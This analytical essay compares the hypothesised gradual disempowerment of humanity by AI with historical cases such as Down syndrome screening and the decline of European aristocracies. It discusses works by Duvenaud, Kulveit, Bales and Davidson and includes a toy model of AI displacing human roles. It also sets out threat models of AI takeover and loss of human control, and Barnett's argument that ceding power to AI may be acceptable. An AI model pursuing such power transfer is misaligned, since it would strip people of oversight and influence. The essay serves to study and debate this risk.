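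Screening for Down syndrome most resembles the AI hypothesis in that a few institutions decide which options everyone else can choose from. In most other respects, a different case is closer. Ithaca's travelers lost something they had themselves stopped using, as people would if they lost influence by relying on AI. The feedback loop is clearest for Auslan, because each deaf child who doesn't learn it leaves the next with fewer people to sign with. Several cases together therefore make a better historical model of gradual disempowerment than screening alone.

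People also lose different things in these cases. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means someone else has illegitimate power over you. Incapacitation means you can no longer build a good life, for example because you can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilization. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but his definitions apply equally well to gradual disempowerment.

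Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement do not depend on how many people there are. Incapacitation would normally involve a loss of support, while the other two are losses of standing. A fall in the number of children born with Down syndrome does not by itself do any of these things to people who have the condition. The AI hypothesis has the opposite pattern. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people who stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence.

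### Sensible choices from a short menu

A couple deciding about a pregnancy think about their own lives, and a manager deciding whether to fill a vacancy thinks about her budget. Neither has much reason to look up the national figures. *The Last Children of Down Syndrome* (2020) describes the calls Grete Fält-Hansen, of the Danish Down syndrome association, gets from strangers. One couple had waited for a reassuring screening result before telling friends and family about the pregnancy. They explained that they would have had an abortion if the baby had Down syndrome, but their daughter was then born with it. Nothing in the story suggests they had a view about how many people with Down syndrome Denmark should have.

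Most people may accept the combined result of their separate choices, even if nobody chose that result. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* gives the example of an endless arms race, an outcome that no participant wanted. The countries involved might all gladly stop together, but many couples could look at the birth figures and still make the same decision. AI could produce both kinds of outcome. A shop owner who replaces a cashier may be content with the result, while two governments that automate their armies out of fear of each other may both regret it.

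Duvenaud (2025) argues in *Will AI make us obsolete?* that people could lose control of civilization without any plot, because developers build better replacements for them in almost every role. But the developers are building those replacements on purpose, much as Danish officials designed a screening program whose effect on births they could foresee. The officials answered to a parliament that had debated the purpose of screening, whereas companies that sell AI answer mainly to their owners unless a government steps in.

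An option can also stay legal while becoming harder to choose. In the California Association of Natural Family Planning's *Prenatal Screening* (2025), a mother expecting her tenth child recalls politely declining a screening test, as she always had. This time the doctor, somewhat exasperated, pressed her and said the test was meant "to weed out Down syndrome". In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Duvenaud predicted similar pressure to use AI. Once machines are better at surgery, he said, a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge will look as irresponsible as one that lets a visiting child operate. Nobody forbids the older option in either example, but anyone who chooses it has to explain why. The pressure would be easier to justify in the hospital, where a worse surgeon could kill the patient.

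When many people contribute to an outcome, those who object to it may still look for one person to accuse. In July 2011, 37 parents and supporters in New Zealand complained to the International Criminal Court about screening for Down syndrome, according to Scientific American's *Unnatural selection* (2011). They accused their state, and the health minister in particular, of crimes against humanity. The charge fits badly, because couples made the decisions about their own pregnancies. But the complainants picked the person with the most influence over the options couples were offered. Young's account of structural injustice would assign responsibility in roughly the same way, with the largest share going to the minister, but would not assign guilt. By the same reasoning, the heads of AI companies and the officials who regulate them would bear more responsibility for gradual disempowerment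 than a shop owner or a job applicant.

The same prenatal tests had very different effects in Denmark and the Netherlands, which is a reason to doubt that AI will have the same effect everywhere. Jedlička bases this argument on institutions. He thinks the European Union's rules on employment and social security may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese government can control how companies deploy AI. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect humans to lose influence worldwide, because countries that hold back on AI will fall behind. Screening creates no such pressure, and lower uptake did not make the Netherlands poorer or weaker than Denmark.

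### Choosing about others and about oneself

Prospective parents decide whether someone else will be born, whereas the AI hypothesis is about people who make themselves dispensable. At first, though, the use of AI at work looks more like screening. A manager who stops hiring beginners makes a choice about other people and keeps her own job. She is harmed only later, if her employer finds that it can do without her too. Until then, the harm falls on young applicants and she may not feel it, whereas Ithaca's travelers eventually felt the effects of their own decisions.

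Like most Danish parents of children with Down syndrome, the couple who called Fält-Hansen learned of the condition only after the birth, and so joined a group they had planned to avoid. New families therefore keep joining the group despite screening, including some who would have chosen otherwise had they known and may now campaign for better schools. It's hard to think of an equivalent for AI, unless managers who replaced their staff with AI later lose their own jobs and campaign against it.

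The people AI displaces are also alive and can vote. At recent birth rates, only about one Dane in 4,000 would eventually have Down syndrome, so the group depends heavily on other voters' sympathy. Wage earners and their families probably make up most of the electorate in every rich democracy. Americans who voted against data centers in November 2026 showed that such voters can act on complaints about AI.

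Duvenaud doubts that votes will be enough. He expects politicians to promise that people will stay in charge and then find that they have no workable way to slow automation. He also points out that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. In his view, people who live on government payments would have the time and motive to become full-time activists, and governments would restrict their freedom to protest in order to survive. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noticed a tension between predicting that people will lose their political power and predicting that they will be unusually good at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed that the activists' strength would provoke the crackdown. That is possible, but people would then have a period of unusual political strength before the crackdown, and a government might respond by giving them what they asked for instead.

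### Why births reach a floor and human jobs might not

Two simple models show the difference that competition makes. The first is the formula applied earlier to Denmark, which multiplies the rates of uptake, detection and termination to find the share of births prevented.

With the same round numbers, for every 100 children with Down syndrome who would be expected in a year without screening, 23 are born in the first year of full screening, and the number is the same in the second year and the tenth. It falls only once because each year brings a new set of pregnancies, which the previous year's decisions do not reduce.

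Social pressure could lower this floor, but not to zero. If every woman accepted screening and nothing else changed, about 15 in 100 affected children would still be born. To eliminate affected births, the tests would have to find every case and every couple would have to end the pregnancy. Denmark roughly fits the model, since affected births there fell by about half when the state offered screening to everyone and then stayed near that level for over a decade.

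The second model is for competition between people and AI. It uses odds, meaning the number of roles that people hold for each role that AI holds. If people start with 99 percent of roles, the odds are 99 to 1. Suppose that organizations with people in a role do worse than organizations with AI in it, so that the odds shrink continuously at a rate of 20 percent a year:

odds after t years = 99 × e^(−0.2t)

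| Years | Share of roles held by people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 40 | 3% |
| 46 | 1% |

If the odds instead fell by 20 percent once a year, the halfway point would come slightly sooner, after about 21 years. Either way, the odds would keep falling toward zero, because each year's decline would start from the level the previous year ended at.

Both models are illustrations. Nobody has measured a 20 percent disadvantage, and in many jobs people may still have the advantage. The second model also leaves out the teams of people and AI that *Who's in Charge?* expects to come first, and it counts roles rather than influence. But it does show how a constant yearly disadvantage can have a small effect at first and a much larger one later. The human share drops by only six points in the first ten years, but by about 45 points between years 20 and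 30. Someone watching the first decade could reasonably conclude that little was happening.

Zvi expects something like the second model by default, with those who cede more control to AI winning at the expense of those who cede less. Reserving a share of roles for people is one of several things that could stop this. If the law or customers' preferences reserved 30 percent of roles, the human share would settle at about 30 percent even if AI took nearly all of the rest. The human share would then have a floor, much as births do. Roles such as judge or elected official seem good candidates for protection. The floor would last only as long as the protection did, and a country might drop the protection if rivals without it were pulling ahead.

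A government could also change the disadvantage. If a tax on AI turned the 20 percent disadvantage into a 5 percent advantage at the halfway point, people would hold 62 percent of roles ten years later instead of 12 percent. This assumes that enough people would still know how to do the work, which becomes less likely the longer the government waits.

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that coordination should not be too hard, because governments can regulate companies and only a few companies and countries lead in AI. Since these leaders will deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to keep its agreements now so that the others will keep theirs later, and trustworthy AI could help them negotiate. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. In the model, people have plenty of time but see little reason to act. After ten years,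 the only visible warning would be a fall of six points, and they would have another 13 years before they lost half of all roles. Davidson's argument is more reassuring if someone is measuring the trend and a government is willing to act on small changes.

### Rights without being needed

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. He says he would not be very afraid of a machine government that still needed people, and would be much more afraid of a human government that did not. People with Down syndrome are a partial counterexample, because from the 1970s onward they gained schooling, medical care and, in Spain, the vote, although no economy depended on their work.

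A defender of the hypothesis can answer that people with little leverage of their own had parents, teachers and doctors who were needed. These allies worked, paid taxes and voted, and they used the leverage this gave them to help. If no humans were needed, nobody would have such allies. This answer probably saves the hypothesis from outright refutation, but a defender who gives it also concedes that a group can do well without economic leverage if somebody powerful cares about it. The question then becomes whether the owners of AI, or the AI systems themselves, would care about everyone else.

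The comparison also depends on the cost of support. Only about one American in 1,500 has Down syndrome, so the country could support the whole group well at little expense per taxpayer. Supporting everyone who loses a job to AI would cost far more in today's economy. But Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large. If it were a thousand times as large, everything people now produce would equal 0.1 percent of its output, so supporting them generously would take only a small share of it.

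Duvenaud thinks the danger comes later, when growth makes land or energy scarce again. A family living comfortably on an acre might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual minds. Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so AI could leave it to people and expand elsewhere. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement, and compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government might decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows one plot at a time, each new neighbor has a reason to take a little more.

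New England's coastal marshes disappeared through uncoordinated choices. If human disempowerment happened the same way, people's safety would depend less on the machine economy's wealth than on whether somebody had the authority to set a limit for all of it. Duvenaud concludes that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but he also finds this frightening because a bad global arrangement could be permanent.

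### The aristocracy as a rival model

European aristocrats are a closer parallel to humanity's predicted position than people with Down syndrome are. They lost influence even though their births did not fall, and many kept their property while a more productive group overtook them. Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as a warning. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, yet they missed out on most of the new wealth.

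The blogger Beren explains how this could happen in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Before industrialization, capital was mostly farmland, with modest and fairly predictable returns. The new fortunes came from factories, mines and railways. A newcomer could buy one factory with a small loan, reinvest the profits and soon overtake a landowner. To keep their share of the economy, aristocrats would have had to own a slice of everything, including companies that did not exist yet. Ordinary investors have the same problem with AI. Duvenaud noted in 2025 that most of the big AI companies were private, so ordinary people who expected AI to succeed could not directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, even though nobody had set out to exclude the public.

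British records suggest that owning the old kind of capital nevertheless protected aristocrats for a long time. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, which value people's estates at death. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the mean wealth of British peers peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, then fell to about £5 million. The peak came more than a century after industrialization began. The fall of about three-quarters is much larger than Duvenaud's phrase "a little bit poorer" implies, but £5 million is still a fortune. The average may also overstate the wealth of the old landowning families, because rich bankers and brewers were joining the peerage during this period.

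Readers of Beren's post objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. Belgian wealth figures seem to support them. The Brussels Times' *A dying breed?* reports that only 54 of Belgium's 500 richest families are noble, but that those 54 own €79.85 billion of the group's €142.4 billion, or 56 percent. However, some of the 54, including the Solvay family, became noble only about a century ago. The Belgian nobility has stayed rich partly by giving titles to industrialists, so the figure is weak evidence of what happened to the landowners of 1800.

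One reader pointed out a more important difference. If developers learn to build AI that reliably serves its owners, people who own capital will also have tireless agents working to enrich them. Aristocrats had no such advantage in the Industrial Revolution. To match it, those who owned a certain share of the land would have needed the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to their interests. This advantage helps only people who own capital.

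Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, draws a different lesson from the same history. In a January 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argued that peaceful disempowerment might be acceptable. He did not see the aristocracy's decline as a tragedy, because aristocrats did not necessarily live worse as their class lost power, and nearly everyone else gained. Commenting on Beren's post, he added that aristocrats were individuals, not a class with a single interest, and that some became industrialists and profited greatly. In his view, people today could likewise benefit from AI as individuals, come to regard AI systems as people whose interests count, and perhaps upload themselves to computers and join them.

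The first part of Barnett's argument is that individuals need not suffer. He compares future people to retirees, who live on savings and pensions and rely on the law to protect them from a society that could easily overpower them. Another reader asked whether chimpanzees could have protected their habitat from humans by passing laws. The chimpanzee comparison is a little unfair, since people already have courts and AI systems would start out within that legal system. But Barnett's reply does not account for a difference between aristocrats and future workers. An aristocrat who lost his estate could get a job, while someone who owned no capital in an economy that no longer needed human work would have nothing to fall back on. A retiree's pension is also safe partly because working people and their governments expect to need pensions too.

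The second part is that AI systems may deserve a share of power. The decline of the aristocracy was good largely because those who gained from it were plainly people, with lives that could go better or worse. It is uncertain whether AI systems have such lives, and the historical comparison can't settle the question. If they do, a future in which humans kept all power might be seriously unjust, and Barnett would be right to object to it.

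Duvenaud doubts that unguided competition would produce successors worth stepping aside for. Competition rewards growth, he argues, and the systems that grew fastest might not care about anything people value, or might mistreat other AI systems. He expects that in a good future people would hand most decisions to AI, provided they would approve of the results if asked. This resembles an example that Bales borrows, of a basketball coach who, with the players' consent and for their benefit, tells them what to do. So Barnett and Duvenaud disagree less about whether people should hand over control than about whether it is safe to do so before settling the terms.

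The choice of historical model also tends to prejudge whether the decline would be bad. Comparing humans to the aristocracy suggests that they are a privileged few losing power they had no special right to, while comparing them to people with Down syndrome suggests that they are a vulnerable group that deserves protection. Humans could resemble the aristocracy first and the vulnerable group later, since they now hold nearly all the power on Earth and might eventually hold very little.

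### Would preferring an AI insult people?

If the expressivist objection carried over from screening, a company that gave a job to an AI system instead of a qualified applicant would be expressing a negative judgment about human beings.

Buchanan's reply is even stronger here than it is for couples. A manager can regard an applicant as her equal and still choose the cheaper option. Asch's complaint that a single trait stands in for the whole person is also much weaker here. Many people think parents should not make their acceptance of a child conditional on one trait, but employers are supposed to choose by how well someone would do the job. A translator who loses a contract to a faster translator has not been insulted, and it's hard to see why losing it to faster software would be different.

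One gap in Asch's argument about prenatal screening does not arise in hiring. A couple pass over a possible child, so people with the condition receive a message only if they see themselves in the fetus. A company passes over an existing person, so any insult reaches her directly, unless the company never advertised the job and she never learns that it might have existed.

Magnusson's version of the expressivist objection applies only partly to gradual disempowerment. He objects to state policies that give some citizens a lower status than others, such as making poor people who need benefits deal with an AI system while wealthy taxpayers can still talk to an official. If a tax office replaced all its staff with AI and treated every taxpayer alike, his objection would not apply, but people might still lose influence, as gradual disempowerment predicts.

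The objection is stronger against some of the reasons people give for replacing human judgment. Kulveit and colleagues predict that human decision-making may come to seem inefficient or a security risk. Davidson thinks this view could be reasonable once AI is reliable, and compares leaving decisions to humans with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Disability rights advocates found the same comparison insulting when *From Chance to Choice* made it using a card game.

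Davidson's point is about competence, and he may be right that AI will make better decisions. But children also can't vote, so the comparison can easily shift from how well people decide to whether they should have a say at all. People could reasonably object to that judgment about their standing even if every claim about their competence were true. When Spain gave the vote to people with disabilities whom its courts had excluded, nobody had to show that they would choose better governments than anyone else.
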